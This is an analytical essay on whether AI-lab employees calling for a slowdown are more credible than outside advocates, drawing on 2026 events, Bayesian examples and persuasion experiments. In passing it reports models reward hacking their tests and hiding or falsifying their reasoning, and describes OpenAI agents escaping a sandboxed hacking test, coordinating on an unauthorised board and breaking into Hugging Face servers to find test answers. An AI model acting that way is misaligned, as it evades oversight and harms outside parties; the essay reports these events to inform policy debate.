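# Insider and Outsider Advocacy in AI Safety: Can Employees of Frontier Labs Credibly Support Pressure for a Slowdown?

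## Insiders, outsiders and the demand to slow down

Since 2023, scientists, campaigners and company executives have repeatedly and publicly called for slower development of advanced artificial intelligence. Some of the most prominent appeals come from people whose job is to build it, and politicians give these special weight. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that when the Arizona congresswoman Yassamin Ansari demanded a pause in November 2026, she pointed to warnings from "the engineers and scientists at the world's leading AI companies". A common reason for trusting such warnings is that the people giving them know the technology and risk their salaries by speaking out.

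Frontier labs are companies that develop the most capable general AI models. They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, Google DeepMind, and Meta. A lab may have unreleased models that are much more capable than any it sells. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports that more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside those two companies told her that many employees no longer believed their strongest unreleased models could be safely released to the public.

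*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes two risks that the workers fear, each of which makes the other worse. Misalignment is when a system's goals or behaviour differ from what its developers intended, possibly in ways that stay hidden until the system has more autonomy. Recursive self-improvement is when AI systems take over the work of designing and training their successors. A misaligned model in that role could shape later models faster than people could check them. According to Mills's sources, the checks are already under strain. Labs train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for passing tests, and more capable models get better at passing them by cheating. Developers have tried to catch this by reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, but some of the most advanced internal models hide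 their reasoning or write a false account of it.

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could "kill all humans" within a decade at more than 10 per cent, The Irish Times reports. Many experts disagree, including Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist. He considers the danger of an unstoppable AI takeover overblown, according to *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) by TVW, a public-affairs broadcaster in Washington State.

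It seems strange to believe anything like Hubinger's figure and still work at a frontier lab. Anthropic, quoted in Lawfare, answers that it has made a "calculated bet" that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who care about safety in front. OpenAI has emphasized the benefits more. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, it undertook to operate as if the risks were existential, but also held that stopping forever was neither possible nor desirable, because the gains could be so great.

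Anthropic's bet rests on the premise that somebody will build the technology anyway. That premise would no longer hold if a limit bound every lab. So an Anthropic employee can ask for a law that stops Anthropic without contradicting herself, as long as the law stops the other labs too.

### Who counts as an insider

An insider is a current employee or executive of a frontier lab. An outsider is anyone who argues about AI policy without working at one, including academics, campaigners, protesters and independent evaluators. People who have left a lab also fit the definition of an outsider, but they are called former insiders here because they have knowledge from working inside a lab. Inside advocacy is any attempt by insiders to change policy, whether they try to persuade their employer, the public or governments. Outside advocacy is any attempt by outsiders to change the conduct of labs or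 governments, including through research, lobbying and street protest.

Employment is a convenient test because anyone can check it, but it is only a stand-in for what a listener cares about: what the speaker has seen, what they stand to lose, and how freely they can talk. It is usually a good guide to all three, but not always.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), whose title page describes it as a statement from employees. But he has far more power than most other signatories to slow a lab down himself, and whatever he publishes is also company policy. When he renewed his appeal on 30 November, Anthropic had been a listed company for two weeks, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Chief executives and junior engineers are both insiders, but listeners need to know which of them is making an appeal.

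Contractors fit neither definition neatly. Someone who works at a lab through an agency is not its employee, but it would be odd to call her an outsider. It seems sensible to classify contractors by their access, so that one who uses the lab's internal systems every day counts as an insider and one who rates chatbot answers from home does not.

An evaluator can have unusual access to a lab and still be an outsider. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep them under control, investigated a serious security failure at OpenAI in 2026 and published their own findings. They could examine evidence that the public could not, but OpenAI did not employ them. An academic whose research a lab funds is in nearly the opposite position, as an outsider with money at stake and quite possibly no special access to the lab's models.

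Jacob Coxon became a former insider when he left Anthropic in September 2026, but he still knew what he had known the day before. Such knowledge quickly becomes outdated, as Micah Carroll of OpenAI suggested in a comment on the July letter, which predicted models with significantly graver consequences every couple of weeks.

It isn't always clear even which companies count as frontier labs. John Schulman co-founded OpenAI and is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, a younger company. He is a former OpenAI insider, but whether he is a current insider depends on whether Thinking Machines is a frontier lab. The organisers of the July letter evidently thought it was.

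### What people ask for, and whom they ask

A slowdown is any deliberate reduction in the pace of frontier AI development, but people use the word for quite different requests, including one that would not reduce the pace at all.

The July letter's signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. Pacing, the letter's term, means deliberately controlling the speed of development, which leaves open whether and when to slow down. The government could have agreed to the request immediately without requiring any lab to delay training a model. News coverage easily blurs this distinction. Gold's CNN report, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, opens with staff urging the government to slow development, which is a stronger demand than the letter contains.

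A conditional pause takes effect if a specified event occurs. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed requiring developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before going past successive capability thresholds. On the same day, Amodei wanted the US government to have the power to halt any model too powerful to contain easily. The effect of such proposals depends on who decides whether the condition is met. Amodei also wanted labs to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next, which would be an unconditional slowdown because it would apply even when nothing had gone wrong. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) raised another unconditional slowdown, in which the leading developers might agree to cap the yearly growth in capability.

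According to *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023), the signatories of a March 2023 open letter asked every lab for an immediate pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model.

A ban forbids the work until stated conditions hold. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement whose signatories want to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than people, until there is broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support. A pause can closely resemble a ban. In September 2026 some AI workers urged their executives to pause until the technology had proper safeguards. With nobody appointed to judge the safeguards, a pause on those terms could last as long as a ban.

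People who signed the same letter wanted very different things. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, collects comments from people who signed in July. One OpenAI employee was "not in favor of stopping", while Carroll, at the same company, thought that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or an "indefinite ban". Amodei distinguished slowing from stopping in his September essay, where he wrote that "we must slow the pace" at which labs improve their models, but that pacing "does not mean halting model training". Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous* (2026) quotes both of his statements.

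The effect of an insider's warning also depends on who hears it. An employee who takes her worry to her own managers can discuss confidential results with people able to check them, but those managers control only one company. Insiders can also address staff at other labs. The Irish Times reports that after Coxon left, AI workers at several companies met in encrypted chats and at private dinners to organise, and a former OpenAI employee announced a Coalition of Concerned AI Staff to help workers hold companies to their safety promises. The public can check very little of what an insider tells it. Governments can demand evidence and bind every lab at once.

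This last power explains why so many insiders look to the state. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which each lab gains by racing whatever its rivals do, even if all of them would prefer that everybody went slower. A private agreement among the labs might solve the problem, but people with knowledge of the matter told reporters that the companies feared antitrust trouble. In Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report, Amodei says, "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." Employees who support external pressure are therefore backing limits that would bind their own employer along with its rivals. An employee who asks her lab to stop alone is asking for something different, which would hurt the lab more.

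### The Hugging Face break-in

Much of what insiders said in the second half of 2026 refers to a July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems, with the usual safeguards reduced and the models shut off from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the AI agents (models that act on their own over many steps) found a way online, left messages for one another on an unauthorised message board, and entered Hugging Face's servers while looking for the answers to their test. No human directed them to, and the break-in did not improve their scores. Hugging Face caught the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July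 and admitted its part the next day. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, believed that OpenAI had "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed several earlier signs that its models were escaping their test environments; one internal team had seen agents using a message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not grasp its significance. The company later called the episode a "warning shot", and Altman, until then a leading advocate of fast development, conceded that the industry might have to pace itself.

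### The main appeals, 2023 to 2026

- March 2023: Elon Musk and a group of AI experts ask all labs for a pause of at least six months.
- 22 May 2023: OpenAI suggests international inspection of the most powerful AI projects and a possible cap on yearly progress.
- June 2024: Current and former OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff ask for protection when they warn of risks, in South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*.
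- 2025: Signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence ask for a conditional ban.
- March 2026: Unions, religious groups and campaigners endorse *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), for keeping humans in charge of AI.
- 28 July 2026: More than a thousand frontier lab employees publish *Pacing the Frontier*.
- 8 September 2026: Coxon resigns from Anthropic with a public warning, which Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, reports.
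- 12 September 2026: Amodei publishes "We Must Pace the Frontier"; Altman and Musk quickly agree.
- October 2026: 463 AI experts ask labs to keep models with hacking skills off the internet by default, in dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*.
- 18 November 2026: The investor Geoff Ralston (2026), in *Stop!*, asks everyone building frontier AI to stop.
- 22 November 2026: Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, calls for common limits across the industry.
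- 30 November 2026: Amodei asks Congress for a power to halt development; Altman and Brockman ask for limits on superintelligence.

### The question

Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said in September 2026 that AI companies needed to "slow down". Aaron Scher, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation independent of the labs, told TVW that building superintelligence with current methods "would go catastrophically wrong". If Scher had used Steele's exact words, any difference in what a reasonable listener concluded would have to come from who was speaking.

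How much more should a listener learn from an insider's call for a slowdown than from an outsider's identical words? The listener already has some opinion of how dangerous frontier AI development is. Hearing the call from Scher may shift that opinion. Hearing it from Steele may shift it by a different amount, and the difference is what her position inside OpenAI adds. That difference could be large, zero, or even negative if the listener suspects that an insider is speaking for the company.

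## What makes a speaker believable

A listener who gives Steele's words more weight than Scher's presumably thinks Steele is more competent, more honest or less biased. A speaker can have one of these qualities without the others. Competence is the ability to get the answer right, through expertise or access to evidence. Honesty is the willingness to say what one believes. Bias is a leaning towards one answer, and it can distort an honest expert's judgement without her noticing.

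According to Courthouse News, persuasion researchers used to treat bias as a kind of untrustworthiness or leave it out. In *When Sources Honestly Provide Their Biased Opinion*, Wallace, Wegener and Petty (2020) set out to show that people perceive the two separately. In one experiment, 169 undergraduates read an invented story about aid workers deciding where to send help. One worker, Roger, recommended a place called Rutu. Science 2.0's *Fake news or just bias different from our own* reports that participants who learned that Roger had once worked in Rutu thought he was biased, though they also considered him trustworthy, expert and likeable. They found his recommendation less credible as a result. Laura Wallace gave the everyday example of a grandmother who calls her grandson the best soccer player around. Hardly anyone believes her, even though nobody suspects her of lying.

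Wallace said that a biased but honest speaker can still help listeners understand one side of a question, while a dishonest one may never be that useful. A campaigner who has argued against AI development for years can therefore be a good guide to the case for a slowdown, even for a listener who would not trust her to weigh it against the case for continuing.

*Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) draws a related distinction between two kinds of speaker bias. Someone with a knowledge bias has a distorted picture of the facts, perhaps because of her background or because she has seen only part of the evidence. Someone with a reporting bias may see the facts accurately but has a reason not to report them, such as an audience that would dislike them. Lab employees could easily have either. A safety researcher may have taken her job because she already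 feared AI, which would give her a knowledge bias in favour of slowing down. An engineer who shares her fear may hide it from his manager, which is a reporting bias against slowing down.

Listeners decide whether to believe a speaker by asking why she said what she said. Wood relates this to two principles from the psychologist Harold Kelley. If the speaker's background or audience would explain her statement, listeners give less weight to the possibility that the facts led her to it. If her background and audience would have pushed her the other way, listeners think it more likely that the facts led her to the statement, and they believe her more.

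### Testimony against interest and costly signals

Testimony against interest is a statement that would harm the speaker's interests if people acted on it. An employee who owns shares in her lab gives such testimony when she asks for a slowdown that would make the shares fall. A costly signal is an act that shows sincerity because an insincere person would not think it worth the loss. The loss comes from the act itself, so a researcher who resigns in protest loses her salary even if every government ignores her.

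Speaking against one's interest and making a sacrifice to speak can each occur without the other, though people often confuse them. An employee who anonymously tells a reporter that her lab should slow down is speaking against her interest, but she sacrifices very little. A campaigner who goes to jail for blocking a lab's entrance makes a large sacrifice to demand what everyone expected her to demand.

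Speaking out is a credible signal only if the sacrifice is large enough to deter insincere employees but small enough that sincere ones will still make it. Suppose, with invented figures, that an employee who fears a disaster would give up a year's pay to warn the public, while one who only wants attention would give up a month's. If speaking out costs three months' pay, only the frightened employee does it, and anyone who knows the cost can infer that she is frightened. If it costs a week's pay, both speak, and if it costs two years' pay, neither does. In both of those cases, the public can't tell which employee is frightened.

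Even if an employee sacrifices enough to show that she is sincere, the public learns only that she is frightened, and she could still be wrong. Likewise, a campaigner's time in jail is good evidence that she means what she says but almost no evidence that she is right. To infer from a speaker's sincerity that her claim is true, a listener also has to think that her fear depends on the facts.

### An illustrative calculation

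Probability theory can show how a speaker's knowledge combines with what they stand to lose by speaking. The figures in this example are made up for illustration.

A listener thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a slowdown is warranted, and then hears someone call for one. How far she should change her mind depends on how much more likely that person would be to call for a slowdown if it were warranted than if it were not.

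In a hypothetical set of 1,000 situations that look identical to the listener, a slowdown is warranted in 200.

Suppose the speaker is a campaigner who would ask for a slowdown with probability 0.95 if one were warranted and 0.80 if it were not. She asks in 190 of the 200 warranted cases and 640 of the 800 unwarranted ones. Of the 830 cases in which the listener hears her ask, 190 are warranted, or about 23 per cent, which is only slightly higher than the 20 per cent the listener started with.

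Now suppose the speaker is an insider who risks her career by asking for a slowdown. She would ask with probability 0.30 if a slowdown were warranted and 0.03 if it were not. She therefore asks in 60 of 200 warranted cases and 24 of 800 unwarranted ones, so a slowdown is warranted in about 71 per cent of the cases in which she asks.

Finally, suppose that the insider's employer approves of the request, so she loses nothing by signing a letter. Her probability of asking rises to 0.50 when the request is warranted and 0.25 when it isn't. She asks in 100 warranted cases and 200 unwarranted ones, so a listener who hears her ask can put the chance that the request is warranted at about 33 per cent.

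The general formula is Bayes' rule. If W means that a slowdown is warranted and A means that the speaker asks for one, then

P(W given A) = P(A given W) × P(W) ÷ [P(A given W) × P(W) + P(A given not W) × P(not W)].

For the insider who takes a risk, this is (0.30 × 0.20) ÷ (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.03 × 0.80), or 0.06 ÷ 0.084.

| Speaker | Chance of asking if warranted | Chance of asking if not | Ratio | Listener's belief afterwards |
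|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigner | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.2 | 23% |
| Insider who takes a risk | 0.30 | 0.03 | 10 | 71% |
| Insider with employer's approval | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2 | 33% |

For a given starting belief, how far a warning should move a listener depends only on how many times more likely the speaker is to give it when a slowdown is warranted than when it isn't. The insider who takes a risk by speaking would stay quiet in 70 per cent of the cases in which a slowdown is warranted, so nobody should rely on her to raise the alarm. But when she does raise it, she is persuasive because she seldom does so without good reason.

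Her employer's approval removes the risk of signing without changing what she knows. She no longer needs to be sure before she signs, so she is somewhat more likely to ask for a slowdown when one is warranted, but more than eight times as likely to ask when one is not. Removing the risk accounts for the entire fall from 71 to 33 per cent.

But taking a personal risk doesn't make a speaker more believable if she lacks relevant knowledge. Suppose an accountant at the same lab has no idea what its models can do. The probability that she would risk her job to ask for a slowdown is 0.03, whether or not one is warranted. The ratio is therefore 1, and the listener should stay at 20 per cent.

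The result for the insider is also sensitive to her rate of false alarms. If she would ask for a slowdown in 10 per cent of the cases where none is warranted, instead of 3 per cent, the listener's probability that one is warranted falls from 71 per cent to about 43. Listeners can't know a stranger's false-alarm rate that precisely, so two sensible people could end up on opposite sides of 50 per cent.

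The formula has no term for employment, so an outside evaluator with the same probabilities as the insider, 0.30 and 0.03, would move the listener to the same 71 per cent.

### Why a biased adviser can be useful

Calvert (1985), in *The value of biased information*, studied a decision maker who wants the best outcome but must rely on imperfect advice. He showed that under some reasonable conditions the decision maker should prefer advisers with a known leaning, even if they are no cheaper to consult than neutral ones. An adviser who likes a policy will recommend it on weak evidence, so the decision maker learns little from the recommendation. But if that adviser opposes the policy, the evidence must have been strong enough to overcome the leaning. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied the idea to foreign policy and argued that such an adviser gives a leader a warning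 that a neutral one cannot, because a neutral adviser might object on fairly modest grounds.

Suppose, as an illustration, that a legislator will vote for a slowdown only if she thinks it is more likely than not to be warranted, and that she initially puts that probability at 20 per cent. Her estimate rises to 23 per cent if the campaigner asks for a slowdown and falls to about 6 per cent if the campaigner surprisingly declines to ask. She votes no either way, so she has no practical reason to consult the campaigner, whereas the insider who takes a risk could change her vote.

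For a colleague who starts at 60 per cent, the campaigner is the useful adviser instead. If the insider asks for a slowdown, the colleague becomes more confident, and if the insider says nothing, he falls only to about 52 per cent, so he votes yes either way. But if the campaigner declines to ask, the colleague's confidence drops to about 27 per cent and he votes no. Calvert's argument therefore favours whichever adviser could surprise the particular listener, and it gives legislators who doubt the case for a slowdown a good reason to care more about insiders' opinions than campaigners'.

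This assumes that the adviser does not exploit her reputation. *Learning and Signalling* (1997), which extends Calvert's model, describes experts who may slant their information to get the policies they want. An adviser who knows that surprising advice persuades has an incentive to exaggerate how reluctant she was to give it.

Greater knowledge can compensate for bias, but only up to a point. Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025), in *The Choice of Political Advisors*, modelled a leader who can consult an adviser who shares her politics but knows less, a better-informed adviser with a stronger bias, or both. As the informed adviser's bias grows, the leader may first drop her like-minded adviser, because this keeps the informed one truthful. If the bias grows further, she drops the informed adviser instead. A legislator choosing between a sympathetic academic and a lab employee has a similar problem.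 She should accept some slant from the employee in exchange for better information, but beyond some level of slant she would do better with the academic.

### What experiments have found

Psychologists and political scientists have tested whether real audiences react as a rational listener should, mostly by giving people the same message from different speakers.

In a 1966 experiment by Walster, Aronson and Abrahams, a criminal argued for stronger law enforcement. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion* reports that he was very persuasive. A criminal has no general reputation for honesty, so people probably believed him because he had nothing to gain from what he said.

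Eagly, Wood and Chaiken (1978) separated the two biases that Wood describes. Participants read about a small town whose main industry polluted a river. The company could change its waste disposal quickly and risk financial trouble, or gradually and risk permanent damage to the river. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of the environment. The researchers told some participants that he had past ties to industry and others that he had past ties to environmental interests. They also varied his audience, which was either company workers or a group of environmentalists and businessmen who depended on tourism.

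When the lawyer's background predicted his position, participants thought him sincere but doubted that he saw the issue accurately. When his audience wanted to hear what he said, they thought him insincere. In both cases, he was less persuasive than a speaker who defied expectations. By analogy, an employee who calls for a slowdown at her lab's staff meeting should be more convincing than one who does so at a protest outside, even if they use the same words.

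Wood lists several other studies in which speakers who defied expectations came across as more honest and persuaded more people. She also mentions studies that failed to find this pattern. In a 1968 study by Koeske and Crano, a speaker who took the expected position lost a little credibility but was just as persuasive as one the audience knew nothing about. Wood suspects that in some of the unsuccessful studies the audience had never formed a clear expectation.

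Berinsky (2015), in *Rumors and Health Care Reform*, tested the idea during the dispute over President Obama's health care law. In May 2010 he surveyed 1,701 American adults about a false rumour that the law required elderly patients to discuss euthanasia with government officials. One group read only the rumour. A second also read a correction that quoted the American Medical Association and a large organisation for retired people. The other two groups read the rumour, the correction and a further denial, which came from a Republican senator, whose party opposed the law, in one group and from a Democratic congressman in the other. Both politicians had helped to draft the provisions.

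In the full sample, it made little difference who corrected the rumour. Without a correction, 45 per cent of respondents rejected it, as did 57 per cent of those who saw the non-partisan correction, 58 per cent who saw the Republican's and 54 per cent who saw the Democrat's. Berinsky concentrated on the 876 respondents who had passed two attention checks. Among them, 69 per cent rejected the rumour after seeing the Republican's correction, compared with 60 per cent for each of the other two corrections and 46 per cent for no correction.

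The Republican's nine-point advantage over the Democrat could fairly easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.147), and his advantage over the non-partisan correction was only marginally significant (p = 0.068). The evidence on support for the law itself is firmer. Support was 48 per cent among attentive readers of the Republican's denial and 37 per cent among attentive readers of the Democrat's (p = 0.027). About a week later, differences in belief between the groups were no longer statistically significant. Berinsky's second study, that autumn, used only the Republican's correction, so it did not compare messengers again.

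*Correcting misinformation about climate change* (Benegal and Scruggs, 2018) reports a similar test, using an article in which a Republican politician disputed climate science. Some participants read only that article, while others also read a correction from scientists, Democrats or Republicans. The researchers' summary in The Monkey Cage, *Pruitt's EPA denies climate science. Republicans can correct him. Will they* (2018), describes a pilot with 970 people and a larger experiment with 1,338, all recruited online through Amazon Mechanical Turk.

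Republicans and independents were most likely to accept the science when a Republican politician stated it. The effect was largest on whether they considered climate change serious, where it was up to 15 per cent greater than when they heard from a scientist. Republican politicians were also more persuasive than Democratic ones in almost all cases. Since the politicians had no expertise in climate science, this suggests that audiences sometimes give more weight to the absence of an obvious motive than to knowledge. But the scientists did moderately well across the whole sample, and in the pilot, where the wording of the corrections also varied, they did slightly better on average than the Republicans.

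Benegal and Scruggs think that Republicans' corrections about climate change may persuade people because they are rare and can be politically risky. They cite Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman who lost a primary in 2010 after advocating action on climate change. Their experiment cannot isolate that explanation, because Republican voters may simply trust other Republicans. But that would not explain why Democrats also agreed more with a Republican's correction than with one from their own party. Berinsky saw the same pattern among Democrats, although his groups were too small for a reliable comparison.

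*The limited effects of partisan and consensus messaging in correcting science misperceptions* (Chockalingam, Wu and colleagues, 2021) had less encouraging results. The study tested corrections on the threat from COVID-19, the threat from climate change and the effectiveness of vaccines. *Consensus Beats Partisanship*, a short summary of the study, reports that corrections citing a scientific consensus were no more effective, so an impressive source is evidently not enough to make a correction work on every subject.

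Based on these experiments, defying expectations probably helps a speaker, at least for a while and with some audiences. The advantage in Berinsky's study is at most about nine percentage points. No effect in the experiments comes close to the jump from 20 to 71 per cent in the illustrative calculation.

### How far the findings apply to AI

Berinsky's participants judged a claim that anyone could check against the text of a law, whereas nobody can look up whether a slowdown is warranted. This could make the speaker more important, since listeners have less other evidence to rely on, but it also makes it possible for them to explain away a surprising statement. Wood predicted that if a speaker's position is too far from the listener's own, the listener will refuse to attribute it to the facts, whatever the speaker's background. Someone who finds the idea of AI killing everyone absurd may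 hear it from a lab employee and decide that she believes it because she belongs to a strange subculture.

The effect also requires listeners to know which position the speaker would normally take. Most Americans know what to expect from a Republican senator on Obama's health care law, but they may have no clear expectation of an engineer at Anthropic. Or they may expect her to exaggerate the power of her company's products, in which case a frightening warning would not surprise them.

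How closely the audience pays attention also matters. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, gave participants a message with two or six arguments from a likeable or unlikeable speaker. Participants who expected to discuss the topic later were persuaded more by six arguments than by two, and the speaker's likeability made no difference to them. This suggests that a legislative aide preparing a bill will care more about an insider's reasons, and less about who she is, than someone skimming the news, although likeability is not the same as credibility. In Berinsky's results, by contrast, the messenger seemed to matter more among attentive readers. Perhaps the speaker matters most to people who pay enough attention to notice who is speaking, but not so much that they consider only the arguments.

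The listener's existing opinion can reverse the effect of credibility. In two experiments, Sternthal, Dholakia and Leavitt (1978, *The persuasive effects of source credibility*) found that a highly credible speaker could be more persuasive than a less credible one, equally persuasive, or less persuasive. They identified the audience's initial opinion as an important factor. An insider who impresses sceptics may have little effect on people who already want a slowdown.

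Audiences also forget where they heard things. *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951) found that participants at first discounted material from untrustworthy sources, but came to accept it as they stopped connecting it with its source. An insider's advantage over an outsider is therefore probably greatest in the days after she speaks. A legislator who votes on a bill months later may remember the warning but not who gave it.

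Insiders could lose further influence if AI becomes a partisan issue. *Partisanship, Politicization, and Climate Change* describes an experiment in which politicisation undermined a statement of scientific consensus for nearly all partisans. Even when people change their beliefs, they may not act on them. In *Is information enough*, Pompeo and Serdarevic (2021) gave people accurate information about Republicans' views on climate change, which altered their beliefs but not their donations. Employees who ask for a slowdown want government action, which is harder to achieve than agreement in a survey.

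### The argument for insiders' special credibility

The case for giving extra weight to insiders who ask for a slowdown can be set out as follows.

1. Insiders know more than outsiders about whether a slowdown is warranted. Without this, their requests would be no better connected to the facts than the accountant's.
2. They speak against their interest when they ask for one. This makes them unlikely to ask without good reason.
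3. They are free enough to speak that their words and their silence both mean something. If fear or a contract kept almost all of them quiet whatever they knew, their silence would tell a listener nothing, and the few who spoke might be unusual in other ways.
4. Audiences respond to all this by believing insiders more.

Therefore an insider's call for a slowdown carries more weight than the same call from an outsider.

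"Carries more weight" has two meanings. The first three premises concern how much weight an insider's words deserve, and the fourth concerns how much people give them. People could ignore a well-informed employee who risks her career, even if she deserves belief, and an employee who knows nothing special and risks nothing could still persuade millions because of where she works.

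## What insiders know and why outsiders are discounted

The case for believing insiders begins with the premise that they know more than outsiders about whether a slowdown is warranted. They plainly do on some matters, and a recent investigation gives an idea of how much more they know. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining whether AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. METR's researchers studied internal performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

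### What only insiders can see

Insiders can see unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026 and kept them for internal use. Rodriguez says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast transcript about METR's findings, that all three are better than any model the public has seen.

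Counting these hidden models changes whether AI progress appears to be speeding up. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the pace had stayed the same apart from one jump. Once METR included the internal models, it estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. So an outsider who denied in October that progress was accelerating might have reasoned well from incomplete data.

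Insiders also have a better view of what is causing the current acceleration. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of it. But Lorica points out that the size of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other labs' models are included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work.

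Insiders also know about failures that never make the news. The public learned of the Hugging Face break-in because the victim disclosed it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". This is one side's accusation in a lawsuit, and it is unclear how serious the other incidents were. But if the number is even roughly right, people at OpenAI had far more evidence than outsiders of how often its models misbehave.

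Finally, some insiders know how their lab makes safety decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group, lists several decisions that OpenAI employees faced around the break-in: how to test a model of unknown capability, whether to supervise it, what to do when they discovered that models were coordinating to escape, and how soon to resume after a partial fix. Any researcher can test a model once it is on sale, but testing won't show how long the company waited before resuming.

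### The limits of inside knowledge

Few employees see all of this. Before the break-in, even leaders at OpenAI missed the significance of something one of its own teams had seen. An employee on another team could easily have first heard of the problem from the news.

An employee's own experience can mislead her. The Indian Express reports that in informal polls and interviews, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR found that the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. Both figures could be right, because a programmer who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for an experiment to finish. But an employee who judged the pace of AI progress by her own gain in productivity would have badly overestimated it.

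Complete access doesn't settle the matter either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were significantly uncertain about how to combine it.

Sometimes an outsider draws a stronger conclusion from less evidence. Anthropic has a policy that requires extra precautions once AI makes its progress about twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much to the research. In its share-offering document, the company said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the confidential version of its report. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she compared the public version with Anthropic's definition and concluded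 that the company had probably crossed the threshold already. She might be wrong, but anyone could have made the same argument by reading carefully.

The most important limit is that judging a slowdown takes more than knowledge of a model. An engineer may know how often a model deceives its testers, but she is unlikely to know whether China would honour an agreement, whether inspectors could detect a secret training run, or whether Congress could write a law that works.

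Suppose a listener thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that continuing at full speed is seriously dangerous, and a 50 per cent chance that a slowdown would help if it is. He therefore puts the chance that a slowdown is warranted at 20 per cent. An insider then shows him alarming results from an unreleased model, which double his estimate of the danger to 80 per cent and so raise the chance that a slowdown is warranted to 40 per cent. Even if she proved the danger, he would put that chance at only 50 per cent. To raise it further, someone would have to convince him that a slowdown would work, and a specialist in arms control is probably better placed to do that than she is.

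### The 2023 pause letter

People discount outsiders because they suspect that outsiders lack access to the facts, don't understand the technology, see everything through an ideology, have a cause to promote, or have warned for years of disasters that haven't happened. All of these suspicions bear on the open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4.

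The signatories wanted the six-month pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all key actors, with governments imposing a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (Future of Life Institute, 2023), the organisers explained that the pause did not cover AI research in general or products already on the market.

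More than 1,100 people signed the open letter early on, and the total later passed 30,000. Signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* reports that Bengio, its founder and one of the most eminent researchers in the field, signed too.

Some signatories worked in or near the industry. Computing's *1000 researchers, CEOs* mentions engineers at DeepMind, and Fortune (2023) names the chief executives of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture. Executives like these had technical knowledge, but their motives were open to suspicion because a pause at the frontier would have given OpenAI's competitors time to catch up.

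*Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (Meyer, 2023) reports Altman's complaint that the letter calling for a pause lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". He had a point, because the signatories could define the limit only by reference to GPT-4, and OpenAI had kept most of that model's details secret, while Altman knew what his company might train next. But he also ran the company with the most to lose from a pause, and he was in a good position to provide the missing detail himself.

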